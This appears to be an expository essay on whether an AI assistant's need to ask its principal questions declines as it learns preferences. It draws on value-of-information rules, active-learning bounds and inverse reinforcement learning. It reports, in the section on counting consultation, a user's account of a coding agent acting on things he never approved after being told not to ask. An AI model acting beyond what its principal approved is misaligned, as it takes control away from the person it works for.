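# Whether an assistant's need to consult its principal shrinks as it learns the principal's preferences

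## The claim that an assistant asks less as it learns, and how asking is counted

A new personal assistant asks a lot of questions in the first week: which airline to book, window or aisle, which callers to put through, whether to turn down a supplier's lunch invitation. A year later, the assistant no longer asks most of them. The assistant books the aisle seat, declines the lunch, and consults the employer mainly about matters that are new or too big to settle alone.

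AI systems now book travel, order goods, answer mail and write software for people, and they sometimes have to ask how those people want it done. The question is whether the need to ask fades over time, as it mostly does in a long employment, or keeps coming back. The assistant is an AI system that acts for a person or group, called the principal, and tries to do what the principal wants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "principals" in much the same sense, for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

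*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes, 1993) modeled a program on a human personal assistant. The program learned by watching and imitating its user, by taking feedback when it made a mistake, and by training on hypothetical examples the user supplied. Watching required no answers from the user, so the program could learn about them partly without asking.

### Intent alignment and the decision to ask

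In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition of alignment, now usually called intent alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the principal wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. Under this definition, learning more about the principal would improve the assistant's work but would not make it more aligned.

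The same standard applies to the decision to ask. For Christiano, whether the assistant should check about the apples and oranges depends on its best guesses about how important the decision is to the principal, how confident it is in its current belief, and how annoying the question would be. It can get these guesses wrong too, and an assistant that misjudges when it may interrupt will sometimes stay quiet when it should have asked.

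Intent alignment doesn't require an assistant to ask any particular amount. Two assistants with identical motives could differ tenfold in how often they ask, because one knows its principal better or works for somebody who hates interruptions. Of Christiano's three considerations, learning the principal's preferences most directly affects confidence. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to the other two, importance and annoyance, over a long relationship.

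The companies that build assistants have adopted similar standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, to avoid piling up assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and to treat excessive caution as a real drawback. Both companies leave the model to judge when asking is warranted.

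A rival system that never asks may be faster, and people in a hurry may choose it even if it guesses badly on important matters. That advantage would last if the careful assistant kept taking up its principal's time with questions every month, but it would be mostly temporary if the questions came largely in the first weeks, as they do when training a new employee.

Asking more does not always serve the principal better. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested web agents on sequences of tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences. Agents that asked about every unknown preference did worse than agents that asked nothing, once the researchers had subtracted a penalty for the questions.

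### Kinds of consultation and ways of counting it

Consultation is any use of the principal's attention to settle what the assistant should do. The assistant asks a clarifying question before acting, to learn what the principal wants. It makes an approval request to get permission for a specific action, whether or not it already knows the answer. A correction is feedback the principal gives after the assistant has acted wrongly.

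Clarifying questions and approval requests can look alike. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that grades agents by the role they leave to the user, distinguishes the user as consultant from the user as approver. An agent writing a report may ask a consultant what the report should be like. With an approver, the agent has already settled on a casual document in bullet points and asks for a yes or a no. Better knowledge of the principal's taste makes the consultant's answer unnecessary. It also lets the agent predict the approver's answer, but that alone doesn't remove the need for approval.

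Corrections are easy to leave out of the count, and omitting them makes an assistant that does not ask look better than it is. Fewer questions save the principal no time if corrections rise to match. If the assistant sends the wrong email, the principal still has to spend time explaining what was wrong, and the email has already been sent.

There are also at least three ways to measure how much an assistant asks. The query rate is the share of decisions on which the assistant consults the principal. The total is the number of consultations in a day or a month. The third measure is the share of the principal's time they take up.

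The claim that an assistant "asks less" may be true of the share of decisions it asks about but false of the number of questions and the time its principal spends answering them. Suppose an assistant makes 50 decisions a day in its first week and consults on 20% of them, or 10 a day. A year later it has taken over far more of the work, and it consults on 1% of 2,000 daily decisions, or 20 a day. The query rate has fallen by a factor of twenty, but the principal answers twice as many questions. If the early questions took a minute each and the later ones take five because only the hard ones are left, the time spent answering rises from 10 minutes a day to 100, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. If the later ones are quick approvals at 15 seconds each, it falls to 5 minutes.

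The query rate also depends on what counts as one decision. *PrefIx* (2026), a study of how agents adapt to the way people like to work with them, includes users who want no confirmation, users who want to confirm once for a group of related actions, and users who want to confirm every action. With the same knowledge of the task, an assistant carrying out twelve related steps would consult these users zero times, once and twelve times, respectively.

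None of the three measures shows whether the consultations helped. In a shopping exercise in *Beyond expert users* (2026), gpt-5.2 helped a simulated user look for a dress and asked 20 questions in 10 turns, eight of them before it had checked the catalogue. The user could answer only some of them. The model asked her several times to confirm that she wanted no pockets, which she had mentioned in her opening message. Better memory alone would remove those repeats, so an assistant's count would fall without it having learned anything new about its user.

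The query rate can fall for reasons other than learning. In the blog post *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco, an annoyed user, reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code works under a standing instruction that the user cannot answer mid-task, so asking "will block the work". The evidence is second-hand, since Milco got the text from the agent. If the text is accurate, the designers lowered the query rate with a paragraph of instructions. Milco complains that the agent then did things he had never approved.

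A better measure would capture how much consultation the assistant needs, rather than how much it does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sketches a test along these lines but reports no results from it. The tester first runs the agent on tasks with no user. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester adds a user who only approves and rejects, then one who also gives feedback and preferences, and so on until the agent passes. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to reach that success rate. Repeating the test after a month and after a year with the same principal would come close to showing directly whether that need shrinks.

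### The two positions

The front-loading view holds that an assistant consults its principal often at first, while it learns their preferences, and rarely afterwards. Some of the clearest statements of this view come from robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues had people first show a robot roughly what they wanted and then choose between movements that the robot proposed. The robot stops asking when another answer would not be worth the person's time. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which presents the same algorithm, explains that as the robot comes to understand what the human wants, "the informative value of new queries decreases". Answers can also be reused. In the web-agent setting of Wang and colleagues, the user answers a question about aeroplane seats once, and the agent uses that answer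 for every later flight.

The recurrence view, whose parts come from people working on different problems, holds that questions keep returning however well the assistant learned the early answers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats repeated questions as a burden and argues that assistants should remember how their users like to be helped, but it also argues that these preferences vary with context and change over time. Someone may let the assistant act alone at work but insist on confirming any message to family. After one message goes out too early, the same person may want to confirm every similar message. The recurrence view adds that a principal hands more over to an assistant that has done well, so the assistant keeps reaching matters that the two have never discussed and where mistakes do more harm. This is compatible with each answer making the next question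 on the same subject less useful, because the view attributes the returning questions to new subjects and to old answers going out of date.

### Where they part

The two views differ on whether preferences stay the same, whether the assistant can tell that a situation is new, whether the stakes grow faster than the assistant learns, and whether consultation serves only to inform the assistant.

The robot of Bıyık and colleagues learns a single set of weights for how much a person cares about each feature of a movement. Those weights stay fixed while the robot learns, but real people's preferences may change. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still finding out what they want, and whose early answers may be only first guesses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to start out uncertain about human preferences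 and learn them by interacting with people. That seems to suit front-loading, but his *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the changeability of those preferences among the important open problems. It would help to know how fast they change. The benchmark of Li and colleagues changes five of each simulated user's 28 settings over four months, but the researchers chose that figure, so it is not evidence about real people.

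An assistant can only ask about gaps it notices. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone for a user, and varies how much of the user's past activity they can see. With more history, the agents asked fewer questions, and a larger share of their questions were necessary. But they got no better at spotting the things that only the user could tell them. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, went from asking about 33.6% of these to 21.2%. Some of the drop in questions was learning and some looks like misplaced confidence, but both would count as progress if we measured only the query rate. A defender of front-loading can fairly reply that this is a defect of current agents, which better training might fix. Telling the agents to look for unresolved points before they started helped them find more, but they also asked more unnecessary questions.

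Stakes, the loss to the principal if the assistant decides a matter wrongly, can grow faster than the assistant's error rate falls. An assistant that gets one $20 lunch order in twenty wrong loses about $1 per order on average. If it becomes fifty times more reliable, making one error in a thousand decisions, but the principal starts giving it $100,000 contracts to sign, the average loss rises to $100 per contract. OpenAI asks for extra care with actions whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and these remain hard to reverse however well the assistant knows the user. However, the principal decides how quickly to delegate more, and may wait until the assistant has earned that trust.

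In the robotics work, a question is worth asking only for the information it brings, which does not describe approval requests well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can therefore require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, for instance where someone has to be accountable for the result. Such approvals may achieve little, since the same essay raises the concern that disengaged users will approve whatever comes up. But the number of requests need not fall as the assistant learns, and it can rise. Some users in *PrefIx* want to confirm every action, and an assistant that has correctly learned this preference will ask every time.

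## What a question is worth, and why its worth falls

An assistant that asks to find out what its principal wants, rather than to get permission, can decide whether to ask by comparing the time the principal can expect to lose without a question with the time a question takes. In the example of the supplier's lunch invitation, the assistant would decline, but there is a probability e that the principal would have liked to go. If so, the principal loses L minutes (the stakes) to apologies and rebooking. A question takes c minutes of the principal's time whatever the answer.

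If the assistant declines without asking, the principal loses e × L minutes on average. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the principal loses c minutes. So the assistant should ask when e × L is greater than c. For example, if 20 minutes are at stake, a question takes one minute, and the chance of error is 10%, declining without asking loses the principal two minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the chance of error is 2%, the average loss is 24 seconds, and the assistant should just decline.

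In this simple case, e × L is the value of information, which is the expected gain from knowing the answer before deciding, before subtracting the burden of asking. More generally, it is the expected result of the best decision made with the answer, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. An answer that cannot change the decision is worth nothing, however much it reveals. If the principal is abroad all week, the assistant will decline the lunch either way, and asking how the principal feels about the supplier wastes a minute. An answer that reduces doubt without removing it is worth more than nothing but less than e × L. If it cuts the chance of error from 10% to 4%, it is worth 6% of L.

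### Why the questions come early

Each answer lowers e for similar decisions, so the next question on the same subject is worth less. This is the more familiar reason to expect questions to come mostly at the start.

A question is also worth more early on because the assistant can use the answer in more decisions. Suppose the assistant estimates a 30% chance of picking the wrong seat, and a wrong seat bothers the principal as much as losing two minutes would. For a single flight, the question is worth 0.6 minutes, less than the minute it takes. With 20 flights ahead, it is worth up to 12 minutes. On the principal's last flight before retirement, it is worth 0.6 minutes again. The 20-flight value is lower if the principal would complain about the first wrong seat, because the assistant would then learn the same thing after one bad flight.

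Reusing answers mostly affects when an assistant should ask questions, and in what order. An assistant that expects to book flights for years gains nothing by putting off its questions about them, and it should start with the questions that affect the most decisions, such as how formal its emails should be. The questions left after a few months tend to be narrow, and their answers apply to few later decisions. An assistant that considers only the current decision will ask too little in its first week, because it ignores the later uses of each answer. All of this assumes that the answers stay true, which they may not if the principal's preferences change.

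### A worked example

To see how fast e might fall, suppose the assistant starts by treating every possible share of lunch invitations that its principal wants to decline, from none to all, as equally likely. After n answers that all agree, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next case will differ. The following figures assume that 20 minutes are at stake.

| Agreeing answers so far | Chance that the next case differs | Expected loss from acting without asking |
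|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6.7 minutes |
| 3 | 1/5 | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 1/10 | 2 minutes |
| 17 | 1/19 | 1.05 minutes |
| 18 | 1/20 | 1 minute |

If a question takes one minute, the assistant asks as long as 20/(n + 2) is greater than 1. It asks about the first 18 invitations and then stops, because by the nineteenth the expected loss has fallen to exactly one minute. The number of questions depends on the ratio of L to c, so higher stakes would mean more questions.

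The 18 questions take 18 minutes of the principal's time and are worth about 51 minutes in total, counting each at its value when the assistant asked it. The first four account for half of that total. The assistant stops at 18 only if all the answers agree. If the principal accepts just one of those invitations, the estimated chance of error becomes 2/(n + 2), and the assistant asks 38 times before it stops.

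The example rests on two assumptions that can fail in real cases. The first is that the principal's answer settles the case, but principals sometimes misread the question or don't know what they want. The second is that only the current invitation matters. The example compares the trouble of asking now with the harm of a mistake now, and leaves out what the assistant would learn from the answer about later invitations.

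That short-sightedness does no harm if the principal notices and corrects every mistake. The assistant then learns as much by acting as by asking, since no correction means it got the case right, and looking one step ahead gives the correct decision. But if mistakes go unnoticed, the assistant can learn only by asking, and the one in the example stops asking too soon. It accepts an expected loss of a minute on every later invitation and never finds out whether the true rate of exceptions is one in ten or one in a hundred.

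### From confidence thresholds to expected value

Dividing both sides of the rule by L gives a threshold of c/L, and the assistant should ask when e is greater than that. In the lunch example, the assistant acts alone once it is at least 95% confident. Early software assistants used thresholds of this kind, though their users set them by hand.

Maes built agents for email and calendars that compared each new situation with the most similar ones in memory. An agent's confidence depended on how closely those situations matched and how consistently they pointed to the same action. Above a "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested the action, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it acted without approval. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could demand more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. This accounted for the stakes without requiring anyone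 to quantify them. Maes described such agents to a wider audience in her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*.

In the older design, an agent below both thresholds did nothing, even when a short question would have settled the matter. Fleming and Cohen's *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (1998) gives the example of an email from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool". The agent has learned to file David's messages in one folder and hockey messages in another, and the two folders score 2.272 and 2.201. The older design would leave the user to file the message. Fleming and Cohen's agent asks the user if the case for asking, which takes into account how often it has recently interrupted, exceeds a "bother threshold" that the user has set. After the user answers, the agent proposes a rule for all later messages with the same subject, so that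 the user doesn't have to answer again.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz used one calculation to decide both when to ask the user and when to act. He worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, a system that estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want to schedule something. LookOut then chose between doing nothing, asking the user, and opening the calendar with a draft appointment. Each option had one value if the user wanted help and another if the user did not. LookOut weighted these values by their probabilities and picked the option with the highest average.

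Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.6 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants help and 1 if not. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants help is below 40%, acting is best above 75%, and asking is best in between. LookOut kept learning by watching its user handle email. If that pushed its estimates towards 0% or 100%, fewer messages would fall between 40% and 75%, so it would have fewer reasons to ask. Horvitz described how this could work but published no counts of how often LookOut asked over time.

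He also let the values vary with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should need more confidence before acting. LookOut also waited longer to offer help with long messages, because users preferred to spend more time on them before accepting it.

A similar threshold on the value of the answer later appeared in robotics. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had a robot consider pairs of possible actions and estimate how much a person's choice between them would improve what it did next. It asked only when the estimate for the best pair exceeded a fixed threshold. In simulated highway driving, this robot scored higher with fewer questions than one that asked at random and one that asked when it was uncertain. The researchers set the threshold to produce roughly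 the number of questions they wanted, not to reflect the burden of a question on the person.

### A language model that estimates what its questions are worth

Calculating e × L is easy when there is one alternative and one possible mistake. For an open-ended request, the assistant needs a way to list what the user might mean and judge how an answer would change its choice. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model for both. They took the underlying idea from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*.

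The agent first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or, in a diagnosis, each illness the patient might have. It uses these probabilities to find the action with the best expected score. Then it considers a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each question, it predicts what the user would say under each possibility, adds each predicted answer to the conversation, and estimates the probabilities again. That gives the expected score of the best action after each answer. The agent averages these scores, then subtracts the score it expects from acting now and a penalty for asking. If the highest result is above zero, the agent asks that question and repeats the process with the real answer, and otherwise it acts.

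Suppose the agent assigns 70% probability to a patient having irritable bowel syndrome and 30% to constipation, and a correct diagnosis earns 10 points. Diagnosing now earns 7 points on average. A question that perfectly separates the two conditions raises the average to 10, so it is worth 3 points, which is the 30% chance of error times the 10 points at stake. If patients with either condition would report abdominal pain, asking about pain is worth nothing.

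Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, two models from 2025, on three sets of tasks. The first combined two guessing games. Identifying an animal from 100 possibilities earned 1 point, and identifying a patient's disease from 15 possibilities earned 10. In the second, the agent saw five of a traveller's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. The third used an online shop, and the researchers deleted details such as size or colour from the shopper's request.

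The researchers compared the agent with four alternatives. One never asked questions, another asked a fixed number, and a third was told to ask if it wasn't confident enough. The last asked until its stated confidence passed a threshold, and they tried several thresholds. The table shows the agent's scores next to those of the best alternative in each case, after subtracting a penalty for asking questions.

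| Task and cost per question | GPT-4.1, value of information | GPT-4.1, best alternative | Gemini-2.5-Flash, value of information | Gemini-2.5-Flash, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games, 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (20 questions) | 7.38 | 5.96 (told to ask if unsure) |
| Guessing games, 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (10 questions) | 4.05 | 3.79 (told to ask if unsure) |
| Flights, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (3 or 4 questions) | 0.28 | 0.24 (90% confidence) |
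| Flights, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 (2 questions) | 0.23 | 0.21 (told to ask if unsure) |
| Shopping, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 (90% confidence) | 0.57 | 0.57 (4 questions) |
| Shopping, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) | 0.50 | 0.51 (70% confidence) |

The scores for the guessing games are consistent with a total over ten animals and one patient, which would make the maximum score 20. In these games, "20 questions" means 20 questions per animal and 10 per patient.

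The agent did well without per-task tuning, while the best alternative varied by setting. It was clearly ahead on the flight task, where GPT-4.1 asked about 1.5 questions per traveller at the lower penalty for asking, at most half as many as under the best policy of asking a fixed number. On the shopping task, it did no better than the alternatives.

In a separate comparison on the guessing games, using Gemini and five costs, the agent's largest lead was 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05. It fell behind the best alternative by 0.90 points at a cost of 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which fits these results if they counted the three narrow losses in the table as matches. The two sets of results are also inconsistent, since the agent scored 5.01 with Gemini at a cost of 0.05 in the separate comparison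 but 4.05 in the table.

The number of questions the agent asked also varied with the stakes, as the rule predicts. When the penalty for asking rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini cut its questions about animals from 8.5 per game to 4.2. Its questions to patients, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much, fell only from 7.6 to 7.0.

In one pair of conversations, the worth of a question changed as the answers came in. In the animal game, it fell from 0.26 points at the start to 0.05, equal to the penalty for asking, by the eighth question. In the diagnosis, it fell from 0.6 to 0.34, rose to 2.15 at the third question, and dropped to 0.04 by the thirteenth. An answer can make the next question more valuable, for instance by making a second illness plausible. So the worth of a question need not fall at every step, even when what the assistant is trying to learn stays fixed.

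These games test only the first of the two reasons for front-loading. Each game has its own animal or patient, so an answer is useful only within that game. An agent that worked for the same traveller all year could reuse the traveller's answers, so it would undervalue its early questions if it considered only the current flight.

A later system, described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), compares asking now with acting and being corrected afterwards. On ambiguous factual questions, it asked less once simulated users could correct it, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for every other method tested this way. When correcting the assistant is little more trouble for the user than answering a question, the assistant may have no reason to ask first, even if it is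 quite unsure.

The same assistant planned meals for simulated users with preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also satisfied about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. Choosing questions by their worth can evidently avoid many of them, even without carrying over what the assistant learns about a user from one task to the next.

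### When the estimates are wrong

The rule depends on good estimates of how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how much of the principal's time an interruption takes, and an assistant may be bad at estimating both. In the lunch example, an assistant that underestimates its chance of error by half stops after 8 questions instead of 18. Its real chance of error is then one in ten, so each decision it makes alone loses the principal two minutes on average, when a question would have taken one. Overestimating the time a question takes by a factor of two has the same effect. If the assistant underestimates that time by half, it asks 38 questions, and the last 20 are not worth the principal's time.

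Dong and colleagues checked the first of these estimates by comparing the probability the models gave their top guess with how often that guess was right. The match was reasonable for animals and worse for medical diagnosis, where mistakes carried ten times the penalty. They did not correct the probabilities before using them, but they argue that the method performs well anyway and that better-calibrated models would improve it.

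That is persuasive when the cost per question is low, but less so when it is high. At a cost of 0.20 per question, the agent scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should do no worse than one that never asks. Unless this result is due to chance, the agent overestimated the value of its questions.

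Dong and colleagues assigned the same interruption cost to every question in a conversation, trying values from 0.01 to 0.20 without measuring how much questions bothered anyone. They call this a first approximation and leave better estimates to research with real users, noting that the rule would work with any cost function. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering task, a message has no cost up to a word limit, after which the cost rises with length. Users could adjust that limit, but it does not account for whether they are busy.

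The older systems were more realistic on this point. Horvitz made the penalty for an unwanted action depend on the user's attention, and Fleming and Cohen counted recent interruptions. If the tenth question of a morning bothers the user more than the first, the assistant should save some of its early questions for later, even though it could use the answers sooner. It would still ask fewer questions as it learned, but it would spread the early ones over weeks instead of asking them all on the first day. Fleming and Cohen's agent kept questions that did not justify an interruption in a "question box" until the user chose to open it.

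## How many questions a fixed set of preferences needs

In the lunch example, the assistant needed 18 agreeing answers before it could stop asking about one kind of invitation. A principal also has preferences about flights, suppliers, meetings and much else, and few people would answer 18 questions on each. The total can be much smaller if one answer settles many cases. Machine learning researchers call the number of answers a learner requests its label complexity, and they have studied how small it can get, mostly assuming that the preferences never change.

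### A threshold on a line

Suppose the principal will take a connecting flight instead of a direct one if it saves enough money, and the assistant knows only that "enough" is somewhere between $0 and $1,000. The assistant first asks whether the principal would take the connection to save $500. If so, the threshold is at most $500, and the assistant asks about $250 next. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about $1. This method, called binary search, takes about log₂(1/ε) questions, where ε is the accuracy the assistant wants as a fraction of the original range.

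An assistant learns more slowly if it only sees the principal's choices on whatever flights come up. It learns something new from a choice only if the saving falls within the range still in doubt, which happens less often as the range shrinks. It needs about 1/ε random examples, so a thousand or more to get within $1. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses a threshold of this kind as its standard example of what a learner gains by choosing its own questions.

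The value of each question falls even faster than the range. If the available savings are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, an assistant that guesses $500 without asking loses the principal at most $125 per flight on average. Each answer divides this maximum loss by four, because mistakes become rarer and smaller. After five questions it is about 12 cents per flight, and few people would answer a sixth question to save that amount.

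### When choosing the questions saves little

The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004) that binary search does not extend to every kind of preference. In his counterexample, a learner has m points around a circle, and a straight line separates the points where the answer is "yes" from those where it is "no". The line can separate any single point from the rest. If every answer so far is "no", the next point could still be the only "yes", so in the worst case the learner has to ask about all m.

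The same difficulty arises when a principal wants the assistant to turn away every sales call, except perhaps those from one caller. With 200 callers, the assistant can hear "no" 199 times and still not know how to treat the last one. Tolerating a few errors doesn't help much, since a learner that may get k of the m points wrong can still need about m/k questions.

The average case can be far better. If every way of dividing the circle is equally likely, the learner needs only about log m questions on average, because most lines leave many points on both sides. Once it has found a "yes" and a "no", it can search for the boundaries between them. But Dasgupta also describes preferences that require many questions even on average. If exactly d of the m points are "yes", in any combination, every strategy needs at least m/8 questions on average. For a principal with five favourite callers among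 200 and no pattern to them, that is at least 25 questions.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) reviews later, more favourable research, which showed that as the required accuracy rises, a learner that chooses its questions always eventually does better than one that doesn't. If the preferences include a rare exception, this advantage may appear only at very high accuracy.

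Dasgupta's main result concerns the simple rule of asking the question that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. If N possibilities are equally likely, this rule needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best strategy. This guarantee is loose, since it allows about 28 times as many when N is 1,000. If some possibilities are much likelier than others, the rule can do far worse. In one of his examples, the best strategy averages fewer than three questions, while the even-split rule can need arbitrarily many.

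### Close calls

Binary search also relies on consistent answers, but a principal who compares two nearly equal hotels twice may choose differently each time. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies learning from answers that get noisier as the two options get closer. Settling a comparison between options that differ by ε takes about 1/ε² answers.

In one example, a person has d separate preferences, all strong except for one of strength ε. A learner that always asks about the preference it has estimated least precisely needs about d/ε² answers, because it asks as many questions about each strong preference as about the weak one. A learner that asks only where it still can't tell which option the person prefers needs about d + 1/ε². With 20 preferences and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2,000 answers compared with 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

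Zhao and Jun were interested in collecting data to train language models, and they wanted the learner to get every comparison right. An assistant can often stop asking much earlier. The one close comparison accounts for 100 of the 120 answers, and the principal would hardly mind if the assistant got it wrong.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of a robot learning a person's preferences. To predict preferences with 10% error, the learner needed 958 questions when it asked at random and 413 with the best method of choosing them. This saving is far smaller than the exponential one in the threshold example. On a test that left out the closest comparisons, the best method needed only about 50. Another method, which chose questions for the information they were expected to provide, needed 563. Its advantage over asking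 at random disappeared as the number of features grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random asking did.

### Learning from corrections across many tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a personal assistant that faces a long series of different tasks for the same person. It divides what the person wants in each task into two rewards. The assistant knows the task-specific reward, which in the paper's example of a self-driving car might be for successful parallel parking. The assistant must work out the lasting reward, which covers what the person cares about in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. A good plan maximises the sum of the two.

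The assistant proposes a plan for each task. If the plan falls short by more than ε, the person corrects the assistant by showing what they would have done. The aim is to keep the total number of corrections small.

An assistant can't determine a principal's lasting reward from a single task, however closely it watches. A principal who always takes the direct flight on one route may hate changing planes, or the connections on that route may be overpriced. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that many different rewards fit the same behaviour in one setting but lead to different behaviour in another. Choosing one of them arbitrarily often generalises badly.

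#### When the assistant picks the tasks

Amin and colleagues first let the assistant design the tasks. In each situation, the person can either stay or leave for a neutral situation worth zero. The assistant attaches a bonus or penalty to staying, and the person's choice shows whether the situation's lasting value plus that adjustment is above or below zero. The assistant changes the adjustment after each choice to find the value by binary search.

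The assistant can search for all the values at once, because each demonstration shows what the person would do in every situation. Finding every value to within ε therefore takes at most a constant times log(1/ε) demonstrations, or O(log(1/ε)), however many situations there are. With 20 situations and values between −1 and 1, four demonstrations are enough to find every value to within 0.1. But each demonstration contains 20 decisions, so the person makes 80 in all.

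A real assistant can rarely have its principal perform invented tasks. It could describe the tasks instead, but Dasgupta notes that people can find a learner's made-up questions unnatural and bewildering.

#### When the tasks arrive in any order

In the more realistic version, the assistant doesn't choose the tasks, and an adversary may even choose them to cause as many mistakes as possible. Amin and colleagues represent the lasting preferences as d weights between −1 and 1, one for each feature of an option, such as its price or how long it takes. The assistant multiplies each feature by its weight, sums the results, and adds the task-specific reward.

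Their method keeps track of which weights are still possible:

1. The assistant starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every possible set of weights.
2. It acts as if the weights at the centre were correct.
3. When the principal corrects it, the assistant compares its own choice with the principal's. Its own choice looked at least as good under the central weights, but was worse by more than ε under the true ones. It can therefore discard every set of weights that favours its own choice even more than the centre did, which is half of the ellipsoid.
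4. It fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining half and carries on from the new centre.

The new ellipsoid includes some of the discarded weights, and more of them when there are more features. With d features, its volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume, so each mistake reduces the volume by at least about 4.4% with ten features and about 2.4% with twenty.

The shrinking can't go on forever. The assistant never discards a set of weights if all of them are within ε/2 of the true ones, because a difference that small can't account for a shortfall of more than ε. The ellipsoid therefore always keeps a certain minimum volume. Comparing the starting volume with that minimum gives a limit on the total number of mistakes:

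M ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

The total number of questions is O(d² log(d/ε)). This bound does not depend on the number of tasks, so the total is finite even if the assistant works for the same principal forever.

With ten features and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,064 mistakes. An assistant making 50 decisions a day could get every one wrong for its first three weeks without exceeding that limit. But the principal would have to correct at most 5.8% of its decisions over the first year, and at most 0.6% over ten years.

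The limit allows the mistakes to happen at any time. If the principal first travels in the third year, the corrections about travel will come then. Over a long enough relationship, the share of decisions that need correcting must approach zero, as the front-loading view predicts, but corrections can still come in bursts whenever the work changes.

Amin and colleagues also proved that some mistakes are unavoidable. For any method, even a randomized one, there are preferences and a sequence of tasks that cause Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes on average, meaning at least a constant times d log(1/ε). In their construction, the right choice in each task depends on a single feature, and an adversary sets the task-specific reward so that both options are equally likely to be right given everything the assistant has learned. The assistant makes about d/2 mistakes in one pass through the features, and the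 adversary can repeat this about log(1/ε) times.

### Who notices the mistakes

The limit applies only to corrections, but the principal also has to look at every proposal to see whether it needs correcting. At 50 proposals a day and ten seconds each, that takes about 51 hours a year, in the tenth year as much as in the first. An assistant could almost stop making mistakes without saving its principal any of this time.

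Amin and colleagues defend the requirement on two grounds. The principal only has to judge whether a plan is good enough, not measure how far it falls short. They also say that a bad plan arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the principal doesn't notice it's bad. This second argument is weak for a personal assistant, whose mistakes may come to light months later, for example when a neglected supplier drops the principal as a customer.

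The principal could stop checking once the assistant had identified the weights accurately enough. Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could cause another mistake, every weight at the centre is within ε of the true one. But an assistant can't bring this about if it can't choose its tasks. If it goes a year without a correction, it may have learned everything, or its tasks may not have tested what it hasn't learned.

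Training AI systems from human comparisons raises a related problem. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing methods with statistical guarantees need human feedback in every round, which it calls impractical. It proposes updating less often and choosing better questions.

Corrections are also less informative in another version of the problem, where the principal doesn't give a complete demonstration but shows only one example of what they would have done from the point where the assistant went wrong. Chance events affect a single example, so the assistant collects a batch before it updates its weights. The limit then grows with d²/ε², ignoring logarithms, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the limit by about a hundred.

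### What a broader job adds

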